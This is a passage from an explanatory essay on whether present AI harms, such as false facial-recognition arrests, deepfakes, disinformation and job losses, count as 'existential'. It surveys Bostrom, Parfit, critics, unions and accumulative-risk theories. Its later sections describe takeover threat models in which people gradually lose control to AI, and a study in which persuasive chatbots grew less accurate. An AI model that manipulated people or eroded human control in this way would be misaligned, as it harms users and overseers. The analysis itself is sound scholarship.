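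Calling a harm "reversible", though, should mean only that the victim can return to something close to the life he or she would otherwise have had. Nobody can give Williams back her six months, but if that made a harm irreversible, every harm would be. Dropped charges, a cleared record and compensation all help. They help less if the person has meanwhile lost a job or a home, so a harm that was easy to reverse in the first week may be hard to reverse a year later.

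An arrest also carries a small risk of death. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million. The possibility that an armed arrest kills somebody is enough to satisfy the word "could" in the definition, but it is a weak reason to call the whole category existential.

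Harris asked whether such an imprisonment is existential for the father's *family*. The published accounts focus on the person in jail, and none describes a family that broke up as a result. Harris also blamed biased software. Yu and Wessler report that most of the known victims are Black, though Williams and Dillon are white. Biometric Update notes that the top-ranked programs now perform almost equally well across groups in government tests. Greater accuracy would reduce false matches but would do little to stop detectives from treating a match as proof.

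### Sexual deepfakes

In Harris's example, a woman's abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake pictures. Even if he never publishes them, the threat can give him power over where she goes, whom she talks to and whether she leaves, and it can last as long as he has the pictures or can make new ones.

Publication adds a harm that is unusually hard to undo. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of someone without their consent, or to threaten to do so. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps with copies on large platforms but doesn't remove those saved on people's phones, and the victim may never know who has one.

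The picture may be permanent, but the harm meets the definition only if it permanently destroys what the woman needs to go on. In most cases it probably doesn't. She may change jobs, move to another town and lose friends, and still build a life she wants to live. The harm is severe and only partly reversible, and it may feel terminal to her for months or years.

In at least one case, the feeling that a threat was existential helped to cause the victim's death. CBS News reported in 2025 that a sixteen-year-old boy in Kentucky had killed himself after blackmailers sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded $3,000 to keep it private. In principle, he could have recovered from everything they threatened to do, but it seems he died because he could not see that at the time. Many of these threats work because the victim comes to believe there is no way out. In such cases it would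 be a mistake to treat "feels existential" as a harmless exaggeration, because how a threat feels can affect whether the victim dies.

### Disinformation

Harris's fourth question is about democracy, and the evidence is less direct than for the other three. For AI-made falsehoods to end a democracy, people would have to see and believe them, those beliefs would have to change how people vote or whether they accept the results, and the damage would have to become permanent. Researchers have mostly studied whether AI can change people's minds.

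In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI models about political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Harris, however, described a "flood" of falsehoods. Most people see such posts in passing, whereas the study's participants sat down to talk with a chatbot. Accurate arguments can also persuade, so persuasion is not the same as disinformation. The findings apply more directly to chatbots that people willingly consult about politics, which could become dangerous if the companies running them want a particular result.

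Even a small shift in opinion can decide a close election, but an election won by deceit is a reversible harm as long as voters get another chance. It becomes existential for a democracy if the winner abolishes fair elections, or if so many citizens stop believing any result that no government can claim a mandate. The British study measured neither outcome. On present evidence, AI disinformation is a serious harm to democracies and could destroy one. Whether many smaller harms of this kind could together cause a collapse is a separate question.

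### Where the definition is hardest to apply

If a denial of care kills a patient, as the plaintiffs suggest happened to Jackie Martin, then by the definition the threat was existential for that patient, and Harris was right to ask her question. The definition also covers a patient who dies because a human clerk mislaid a form, and a driver killed in a car crash. The word "existential" describes what these people lost, but a government cannot use it to determine whether AI caused the loss or which of the three deaths it could most easily have prevented.

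Genocide is harder because it has two kinds of victim. Each murdered person loses his life, and a people may cease to exist even if some of its members escape. The relational definition can cover both losses. The technical sense excludes genocide unless it is part of something that also ruins humanity's future. Bostrom gives the destruction of several Native American nations as an example of a local terminal outcome. If the same word applies to a genocide and a single death, speakers need another way to say that the genocide is far larger. Bostrom's rows supply one, though a reader may reasonably dislike a vocabulary in which the annihilation of a people isn't existential.

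Whether a democracy has ended permanently depends on how S is described. German democracy ended in 1933 and returned in the western part of the country in 1949. The Nazis destroyed the Weimar Republic forever, but they suspended democracy in Germany for sixteen years in the west and considerably longer in the east. Both descriptions are accurate, but the threat was carried out in full only if S is the Weimar Republic. A speaker who describes S narrowly enough can make almost any change existential for something. For example, the closing of a small-town newspaper is existential for the newspaper, perhaps bad for local journalism, and has almost no effect on journalism in general.

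Bostrom's scope counts people, not institutions, and a democracy may end completely while most of its citizens keep their homes, jobs and families. In his grid, a coup in one country might therefore be endurable for the majority and terminal for the opponents whom the new rulers kill. If a dictatorship covered the whole world and nobody could ever remove it, the end of democracy would also be a permanent loss for humanity. Among Harris's examples, only the loss of democracy could be existential in both the extended and the technical senses.

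Permanence is easier to include in a definition than to observe. Death is plainly permanent, but when a government falls or a reputation collapses, people usually learn only decades later whether the damage was lasting. Until then, they can only guess when deciding how to respond.

### Peace, a war that kills 99 percent, and a war that kills everyone

Part of the dispute about Bostrom's bottom right cell is whether it differs from its neighbors only in the number of people who die. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it also differs in another way. Bostrom quotes his thought experiment, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is larger.

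With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion. Extinction would kill the remaining 80 million as well. The step from peace to such a war therefore involves 99 times as many deaths as the step from that war to extinction. Parfit expected most people to consider the first step the greater loss, but he believed that the second was "very much greater".

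His reason was that the survivors of the 99 percent war could have descendants. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its possible history lies ahead. That history can still happen if 80 million people survive and rebuild, but not if everyone dies. If the survivors could not recover, the 99 percent war would also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and much of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

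Bostrom calculates that if one billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives about a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. The second step in Parfit's comparison then means 80 million deaths plus 10¹⁶ lives that never begin, or about 125 million of those lives for every death. Bostrom also concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million lives.

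The arithmetic is correct, so critics have to attack the assumptions, which Bostrom states openly. He assumes that the value of lives can be added together, and that a life is worth the same whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet. Many philosophers reject the last part. Jan Narveson gave the best-known version of the objection in the 1970s, arguing that we have a moral reason to make people happy but that creating happy people is morally neutral. Someone who never exists loses nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. On this view, the 10¹⁶ lives don't count, and the step from peace to the 99 percent war is larger than the step from that war to extinction, as most people thought to begin with.

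Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She argued that causing extinction could be wrong only because of its effects on people who actually exist, such as early death, pain, and the distress of knowing that nothing will follow. On this view, Parfit's comparison gives no reason to rank a possible harm to future generations above the harms that Williams and Kell have already suffered.

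The objection counts only harms to particular people, so it has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to bury nuclear waste in a way that poisons people three hundred years from now. Most people think it would be wrong, although none of those people exists yet. Defenders of the objection can answer that somebody will be alive then, whereas after extinction nobody will be. But Parfit pointed out that a large change of policy changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people the waste poisons might never have been born under the safer policy, so it is hard to say that the choice made them worse off.

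A person can also care about the future without accepting Bostrom's multiplication. Someone may think that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would end science, music and every other long human project, and still doubt that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom treats the priority of existential risk as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends. Even for those who give no weight to future people, extinction would be a catastrophe for each of the roughly eight billion people alive now, which makes it far worse than any harm on Harris's list.

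## Critics, unions and politicians who call present harms existential

Others besides Harris used the word "existential" for harm that AI was already doing. Around the time of her speech, a well-known critic of facial recognition gave her own meaning to "x-risk", the safety camp's shorthand for existential risk, and Hollywood's actors went on strike over what their union called an existential threat to their careers. Some critics shared most of Harris's worries but wanted the word "existential" dropped from the debate.

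### Buolamwini and the "excoded"

Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, became known for a TED talk in which she showed that face detection software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which fights for people who have experienced algorithmic discrimination. An interviewer for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked what she thought of superintelligent AI as an existential risk (x-risk) to humanity. She answered that the x-risk that concerns her is "the x-risk of being excoded", by which she meant being harmed by AI systems.

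The new word "excoded" is partly a pun on "x-risk", since both begin with the same sound. It also changes the victim from humanity to anyone an AI system harms. In The Markup (2023), Buolamwini counts among the excoded Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police arrested because of AI errors. She adds that "we can all be excoded", and mentions American plans to make face scans the default identity check at more than 400 airports.

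Buolamwini's definition of "excoded" sets no minimum level of harm. A traveler who waits ten minutes for a passport check because a scanner rejected their face has been excoded, just as Parks was. Harris's examples, by contrast, could all plausibly ruin someone's life. But the dangers Buolamwini listed for IEEE Spectrum are much graver than an airport delay. She worries about weapons that select people to kill, and about AI that kills people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and economic opportunity.

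The idea of slow killing comes from the theory of structural violence, which the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung set out in 1969. Galtung counted as violence anything that keeps people's lives avoidably worse than they could be, even if nobody intends it. In his example, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but a death from it today is, because the medicine exists. On this view, an algorithm that wrongly refuses a patient's treatment or a tenant's application can belong in the same category as a weapon, because some of the people refused die sooner than they otherwise would have.

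Buolamwini argues in her book *Unmasking AI* that it is a mistake to see physical violence as "the ultimate harm" (reproduced in AIPressRoom). She also writes that AI does not need superintelligence to have "fatal outcomes for individual lives" (quoted in Werdmuller, 2023, *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*). She mentions false identification of criminal suspects, police robots, and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians.

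This is a better argument for the extended sense than Harris offered, because it explains that a cancelled healthcare plan belongs on the same list as a weapon because both can kill. But it is hard to show that AI is responsible for the deaths. Galtung's test is to compare what happened with what could have happened, and people were dying for lack of care and housing long before insurers and landlords bought software. An algorithm adds to those deaths only if it refuses more people than the clerks it replaced, or wrongly refuses people they would have approved. The rise in UnitedHealth's denials after 2019 is roughly the right kind of evidence, but such figures are rare.

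Buolamwini wants governments to ban autonomous weapons. She objects only to what she calls the "hyperbolic jump" from such weapons to sentient machines that destroy humankind. She writes that companies that claim to fear this outcome could prove their fear by not releasing their tools.

Six days before Harris's speech, Buolamwini was the guest on Your Undivided Attention, a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the technology industry. The episode was released as "Why AI Bias Is Existential", though it also appears as Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023). The summary on the podcast's site gives her view that the most urgent risks are bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies, but it does not describe them as existential. Producers often write episode titles, so the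 title is weak evidence of how Buolamwini used the word that month. It does show that people outside the White House were already applying "existential" to bias.

### Bender and Hanna's "real harms"

Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's effects on communities. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna (2023) listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in health care and the spread of misinformation. Their list includes nearly everything Harris asked about in London, but they dismissed "existential risk" as "fearmongering terminology" that companies use to direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

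Harris wanted people to treat present harms with the urgency that the word "existential" conveys. Bender and Hanna thought that urgency was fake, so they wrote about "real" harm instead. Scientific American printed their article in its February 2024 issue under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

The word "real" also has a weakness. Harms that have already happened are better documented than those that haven't, but a risk can be real before any harm occurs, as it is for a town on a fault line that has never had an earthquake. Bender and Hanna's case against extinction risk therefore needs a reason to think extinction won't happen. They argued that language models cannot reason and resemble enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase. The claim that language models cannot reason was debatable in 2023 and is plainly wrong now. Bender and Hanna's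 account of present harms doesn't depend on it, because a system that cannot reason can still get someone arrested.

They also paid more attention to workers than Harris did. They described management software that makes wage theft routine, contractors who are paid little to label disturbing material so that chatbots will not reproduce it, and employers who lay off people in stable jobs and rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. Counts of jobs lost to AI can easily miss this last harm because the job still exists in a worse form.

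### Whittaker on who is already being harmed

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has made a similar argument about who is at risk. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* describes a *Slate* interview in which she contrasted the harm that marginalized people suffer now with the harm that very powerful people might suffer one day. Her argument is close to Harris's "existential to whom?" but more hostile. Harris wanted policymakers to worry about both groups, while Whittaker suspects that the second group's fears get attention because of its power.

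*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) attributes a blunter remark to Whittaker. According to the paper, she said in her closing keynote at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon on 13 November 2025 that we don't need an AI that kills everyone in ten years to know that AI is "already killing us today". She reportedly listed unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power as the means. The paper's citation gives only the address of the conference's livestream, and no recording or published transcript seems to confirm the wording. The remark fits her other views, and she may well have made it, but a secondhand source is a weak basis for quoting her.

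If the quotation is accurate, she went further than Harris, who mostly asked questions and spoke of what "feels" existential. Taken literally, the claim of "killing us" would need evidence about particular victims, because surveillance and concentrated power can lead to deaths but do not kill anyone by themselves.

### Eisikovits on the loss of human abilities

Nir Eisikovits, who used "existential" in the philosophical sense, did not apply it to any of the harms on Harris's list. In Scientific American, he called biased lending, biased hiring and deepfakes big problems that were "hardly cataclysmic". He thought extinction was science fiction. He wrote that AI was nowhere near able to do damage on the scale of COVID-19, which had killed almost 7 million people, or the atomic bombs of 1945, which had killed more than 200,000. One of his reasons was that AI could not form a goal and plan the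 steps toward it, which AI agents now do routinely.

He wrote that AI weakens judgment and critical thinking and also reduces the role of chance in people's lives. People value a café or a friend they came across by accident partly because it was an accident, and recommendation software replaces such accidents with predictions.

Eisikovits describes a loss that is slight for each person but affects nearly everyone, unlike the severe and rare loss that Harris's older man suffers. People may not notice their judgment declining, because they need judgment to detect the decline. He offers no measurements, so his argument is a conjecture about what people will lose if they stop practicing. Eisikovits does not claim that this loss is existential in Bostrom's sense, but a deep and permanent decline of this kind might even qualify, as a drastic loss of humanity's potential.

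### Actors, writers and news publishers

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, called its own strike on 13 July, the day after Harris met Liz Shuler and other labor and civil rights leaders in Washington. SAG-AFTRA said its members were picketing for a livable wage and for protection against "the existential threat AI poses to their careers". A week into the strike, the Authors Guild (2023) sided with the actors and blamed the studios for refusing a fair agreement that would address "these existential threats".

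AI was only part of what the unions meant. In its summer magazine, SAG-AFTRA warned that acting would not be an option for future generations without a transformed contract, but in the same article it also complained at length about streaming and about inflation, which had cut the real value of minimum pay by 10 percent in three years.

The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use their likenesses forever without consent. *Writers strike* (Dalton, 2023) reports that the studios called this account a deliberate distortion and said their proposal required consent. If Crabtree-Ireland was right, a background actor could have sold all his future work for a day's wage, and "existential threat to a career" would have been a fair description.

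The writers were willing to use AI as a tool, but they also wanted a rule that AI-generated text could not count as "literary material" or "source material", contract terms that help determine who gets credit and how much. Deric Hughes, a board member of the Writers Guild of America West, told Haddon in *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike* that AI "could destroy the Guild". He was describing a threat to the union itself, which could collapse even while some writers went on selling scripts.

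Negotiators made these statements during a dispute, when they had good reason to make the threat sound large. Dalton thought AI was very unlikely to displace writers or actors on a wide scale within the three years of the proposed contracts. But both sides knew that a concession in one contract might not be reversed in the next, so it made sense for the unions to fight early.

The writers struck for 148 days and won substantial restrictions on the studios' use of AI, according to Goethe-Institut's *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood Pen vs. Code*. When they negotiated again in 2026, they dropped a demand for payment when companies train AI on their scripts and focused on their health fund, which was about $200 million short. Quartz concluded that AI "has not lived up to the existential fear". In June 2026, the actors ratified a new contract that includes protections against synthetic performers.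 Dalton (2026) writes in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that another strike never seemed likely.

Both professions have therefore survived the period that the 2023 contracts covered. The restrictions the unions won may be one reason, so this does not show that the unions were wrong. The new contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) explains that the studios proposed the extra year and had to make it worthwhile for members. A union that expected AI to wipe out acting before 2030 would probably have refused the extra year, whatever the studios offered.

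News publishers have used even stronger language. Since May 2024, Google has put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, and readers who find their answer there have less reason to visit the source site. Danielle Coffey, who leads a trade group of more than 2,000 American news outlets, called this "a real existential threat to many in our industry". Helen Havlak, the publisher of the technology site The Verge, said that "the extinction-level event is already here". Both remarks appear in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). Rosa Curling of the British legal group Foxglove also told publishers of an "existential threat to independent news" (Gomes, 2025). Foxglove had complained about AI Overviews to the European Commission and the British competition regulator.

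The publishers have better evidence than the unions had. Traffic to CNN's website fell about 30 percent in a year, and traffic to Business Insider and HuffPost fell about 40 percent, though AI may not explain all of it. The Pew Research Center found that people who see an AI Overview are half as likely to click on a link. Google disputes Pew's method and says the clicks it still sends are of higher quality, but Havlak says her site's data do not support that claim about quality. A publisher can keep its articles out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search.

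At least one site, the travel blog The Planet D, has already shut down after losing 90 percent of its traffic, so the threat to that business was literally existential. The word is harder to apply to journalism as a whole. Klaudia Jaźwińska, who studies AI and the news at Columbia University, points out that chatbots cannot report and that AI companies need what reporters find out. But that need will keep reporters employed only if somebody pays for their work, and the publishers complain that Google does not.

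### A lost job, a lost occupation and a life without paid work

"AI is an existential threat to jobs" can mean that a worker loses a job, that an occupation disappears, or that paid work loses its place in human life. The evidence for each claim is different.

Most job losses are reversible, because a worker who loses a job usually finds another, but some do lasting damage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found that displaced workers aged 35 and over fare worst and take about five weeks longer to find a job. There is also some evidence that losing a job can be fatal. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs, mostly in the 1980s, and found that their death rate in the year after the layoff was 50 to 100 percent higher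 than expected. Those men did not lose their jobs to AI, and the risk of death in any one year was small to begin with.

An occupation can disappear without anybody dying or even being out of work for long. Electric light ended lamplighting, and most lamplighters presumably found other work. SAG-AFTRA was referring to the loss of acting as an occupation when it warned about future generations. That loss would still matter to people who trained for years and think of themselves as actors, and to audiences who would rather watch people.

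In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Senator Josh Hawley (2026), a Missouri Republican, calls work a vocation through which a person supports a family and earns a role in society. He quotes Bill Gates's prediction that AI will leave humans unneeded "for most things" and calls that a "crisis of meaning". He argues that a universal basic income would make things worse because it would replace the wage but not the role. His worry is close to Eisikovits's and to an existential crisis in the philosophical sense, though he does not use the word "existential". Many retired people live well without a job, but they can look back on one, and nobody yet knows how a generation that never expected to work would feel.

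Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has put more weight on the number of jobs at risk. In a television interview in December 2025, he asked what people will do when they have no jobs (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). He asked much the same at an event with union leaders the following spring (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). His staff had already estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, 2025). They got this figure by having ChatGPT read federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. The estimate is a guess about what is technically possible, and it doesn't account for whether employers will find replacement worthwhile or what new jobs will appear.

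### What the labor figures show so far

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The Senate staff's figure of 100 million job losses, spread evenly, would come to more than 800,000 a month.

The count includes only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI. It misses the jobs that companies never advertise and the teams that shrink as people leave, which may account for most of the effect. Goldman tried to capture more of this by modeling AI's net effect, and estimated the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026 in the industries AI affects most.

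Companies may also exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because telling investors that AI can do the work sounds better than admitting that sales are poor. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against blaming these layoffs strictly on automation. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks job cuts, suggested in April 2026 that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs is going to AI. A worker laid off to pay for data centers has lost a job because of AI, even though no AI does that work.

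Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, its highest monthly total ever, and 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year. The losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and unemployment among young technology workers is higher than in the industry as a whole. In August Goldman still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, according to Wilkins, Goldman had reported in a memo that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

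AI has created work too. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centers are 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg points out that subtracting the layoffs from this number would be misleading, because the layoff figure counts announcements, the jobs figure is an estimate, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. A graphic designer laid off in Chicago is also unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana.

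None of this amounts to the end of an occupation, let alone of paid work. But most workplaces did not use AI during the period these figures cover, and even now only a quarter of American establishments do. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that generative AI could displace 15 million American jobs, over 9 percent of the total. The layoffs counted so far come to about 1.4 percent of those 15 million. Senators of both parties, including Hawley, asked federal agencies in March 2026 to collect better data on AI and work, according to *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Until the agencies do, the public will depend heavily on what companies choose to say about their own layoffs.

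### Who extends the word and who rejects it

| Speaker | Who or what is under threat | Use of "existential" |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | Individuals, a family, democracy | Extends it to individuals and families |
| Buolamwini | Anyone an AI system harms | Extends it, through "x-risk" |
| Bender and Hanna | Suspects, patients, workers and others | Reject it in favor of "real harm" |
| Whittaker | People AI already harms | Contrasts present harm with future killing |
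| SAG-AFTRA and the Authors Guild | Careers and professions | Ordinary sense |
| News publishers | Companies and independent news | Ordinary sense |
| Eisikovits | Judgment, chance, critical thinking | Philosophical sense |
| Hawley | The meaning of work | Does not use it, but has a similar worry |

The unions and publishers used "existential" in an established sense, since a profession can come to an end just as a company or a country can. Harris and Buolamwini extended that sense by applying the word to what happens to one person.

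People who agree about the harms can disagree about the word. Buolamwini lists very similar harms to Bender and Hanna, and all three have a low opinion of extinction scenarios, but Buolamwini adopted the safety camp's term while Bender and Hanna rejected it. Unlike all three, Harris accepted "existential" for threats to humanity and, in the same speech, extended it to threats to individuals.

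## Whether present harms can add up to an existential risk

Present harms could be existential in the technical sense if many of them together caused human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Harris raised a different point in London when she asked whether a harm is existential for the person who suffers it. Either claim can be true without the other. A denial of care can kill one patient and affect nobody else. A misleading post hardly hurts the voter who reads it, but a billion such posts might damage a country's ability to govern itself.

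### Current AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI could endanger humanity without reaching human level. They used Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or invent something worse.

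One of their pathways runs from social media to a pandemic. Platforms make their money from advertising, so their engineers train recommendation systems to keep people watching. Posts that make people angry hold their attention, so the systems show more of them, along with more of whatever each user already believes. Users become more polarized and readier to accept false claims. Propagandists exploit this, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did on Facebook in 2016. Trust in government falls, and politicians who reflect their voters' divisions stop compromising. When a dangerous disease arrives, many people refuse to quarantine, wear masks or get vaccinated, and it kills more of them than it otherwise would have.

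COVID-19 showed that the last steps can happen, since false claims about vaccines spread widely on social media. It is harder to say how much the recommendation systems contributed, because opposition to vaccines is much older than Facebook. The pathway also ends in an existential catastrophe only if the disease could already destroy civilization, so in this account AI makes an existing danger worse. If, for illustration, the chance of such a pandemic this century were one in 1,000 and polarization raised it by a fifth, the platforms would have added one chance in 5,000. That increase is small, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives would consider it significant.

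In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of their pathways, tension between states is linked to five of the six sources of risk, because an AI arms race could lead to nuclear or biological war, encourage careless AI development and take money and attention from other dangers. Government surveillance of citizens is linked to only one, a repressive regime that nobody can remove. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called such comparisons "speculative at best". They also deliberately left out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so the diagram cannot show whether AI raises that risk overall.

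### Okezue Bell's statement to the Senate forum

A political version of the idea reached the US Senate five weeks after Harris's speech. On 6 December 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a forum on AI's long-term risks and on "preventing doomsday scenarios" (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, among the participants. It also lists Okezue Bell, president of Fidutam, a civil society group with more than 1,500 members.

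Bell's contribution, Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement*, describes near-term and long-term risks as "often interlaced". It says that solving problems such as biased predictive policing, misinformation and mass surveillance "will invariably support" the development of AI that follows human values. It warns that citizens and democracy may end up in "an existential state of collapse" if nobody deals with algorithmic injustice, unaligned AI and the "digital sweatshops" where poor people label data for little or no pay.

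Unlike Harris, Bell's group claimed that present injustices could help cause a doomsday. But the group didn't explain how in its statement. "Invariably" is also too strong, since a city can abandon predictive policing without learning anything about how to control a more advanced system. The group also didn't say there that the collapse would be permanent, so its use of "existential" is closer to the political sense than to Bostrom's.

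The statement also shows how someone could make both this argument and the distraction claim. It says that effective altruists' focus on existential risk diverts support from groups that fight algorithmic injustice, but also that Fidutam consults the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. It calls the choice between the two kinds of risk a false one. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer said that unchecked AI poses "both immediate and long-term risks", but did not say whether the immediate risks could lead to the long-term ones.

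### Decisive and accumulative risk

The following month, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a much fuller argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good. Ord, for instance, had written that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a significant total.

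Both hypotheses describe the same kind of catastrophe but differ on its causes, so Kasirzadeh can keep the technical definition of "existential" and still connect it with the harms that concern the ethics camp.

She illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the story, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

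Civilization survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots follow. Years of fabricated news have made people distrust one another and the authorities, so efforts to restore order fail. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes under the strain. Governments have too much trouble at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

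The story is a thought experiment that explains well how seemingly separate harms could combine, but it includes much more than present harms. In it, terrorists use AI to design pathogens, hackers can shut down national power grids, and states go to war. The safety camp already counts most of these among its large threats. Without them, the story would have deepfakes, layoffs and biased profiling, and it is much less clear that these would make civilization fall. Kasirzadeh herself notes that not every social risk has existential implications.

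*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adopts this distinction, dividing systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. The accumulative risks are the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the locking in of one set of values, and "enfeeblement" (the weakening of people who rely on AI).

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future without any collapse. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. People influence these systems openly by voting, striking or boycotting, but also just by being necessary.

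AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove this second kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxes and so have less reason to listen to citizens. Competition would drive the change, even if no AI plotted against people. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defense and planning falls behind its rivals. Companies that profit can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next step easier.

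Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably on investments or state payments, with low crime and efficient public services, while machines make nearly all important decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford food and shelter because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the first outcome an enormous loss of human potential, and they think the process could plausibly end in extinction.

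The three accounts disagree about what builds up and how it ends.

| Account | What builds up | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Polarization, rivalry between states, surveillance | Another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, becomes more likely |
| Kasirzadeh | Harms in many parts of society | A shock causes an irreversible collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Work and decisions that people hand to AI | People permanently lose their influence, perhaps while the economy booms |

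Much of what builds up in gradual disempowerment is not a harm when it happens, since people willingly hand over work and get cheaper goods, better medical advice and faster paperwork. Among the present harms in the dispute over Harris's speech, job loss fits this account best. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines this account with Kasirzadeh's in a single pathway called "gradual loss of control". It defines the pathway by a critical event that triggers a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh does, but illustrates it with workers displaced by AI who can no longer afford to live. Combining the two hides a practical difference, because a government can watch for failing power grids and falling trust, while gradual disempowerment may look like success on most of the usual measures.

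### The argument in premises

Without the scenarios, the argument from present harms to an existential catastrophe looks like this:

1. AI harms interact, so together they do more damage than they would separately.
2. They weaken institutions faster than people can repair them.
3. At some point, people try to recover and fail.
4. The loss is permanent and affects humanity as a whole.

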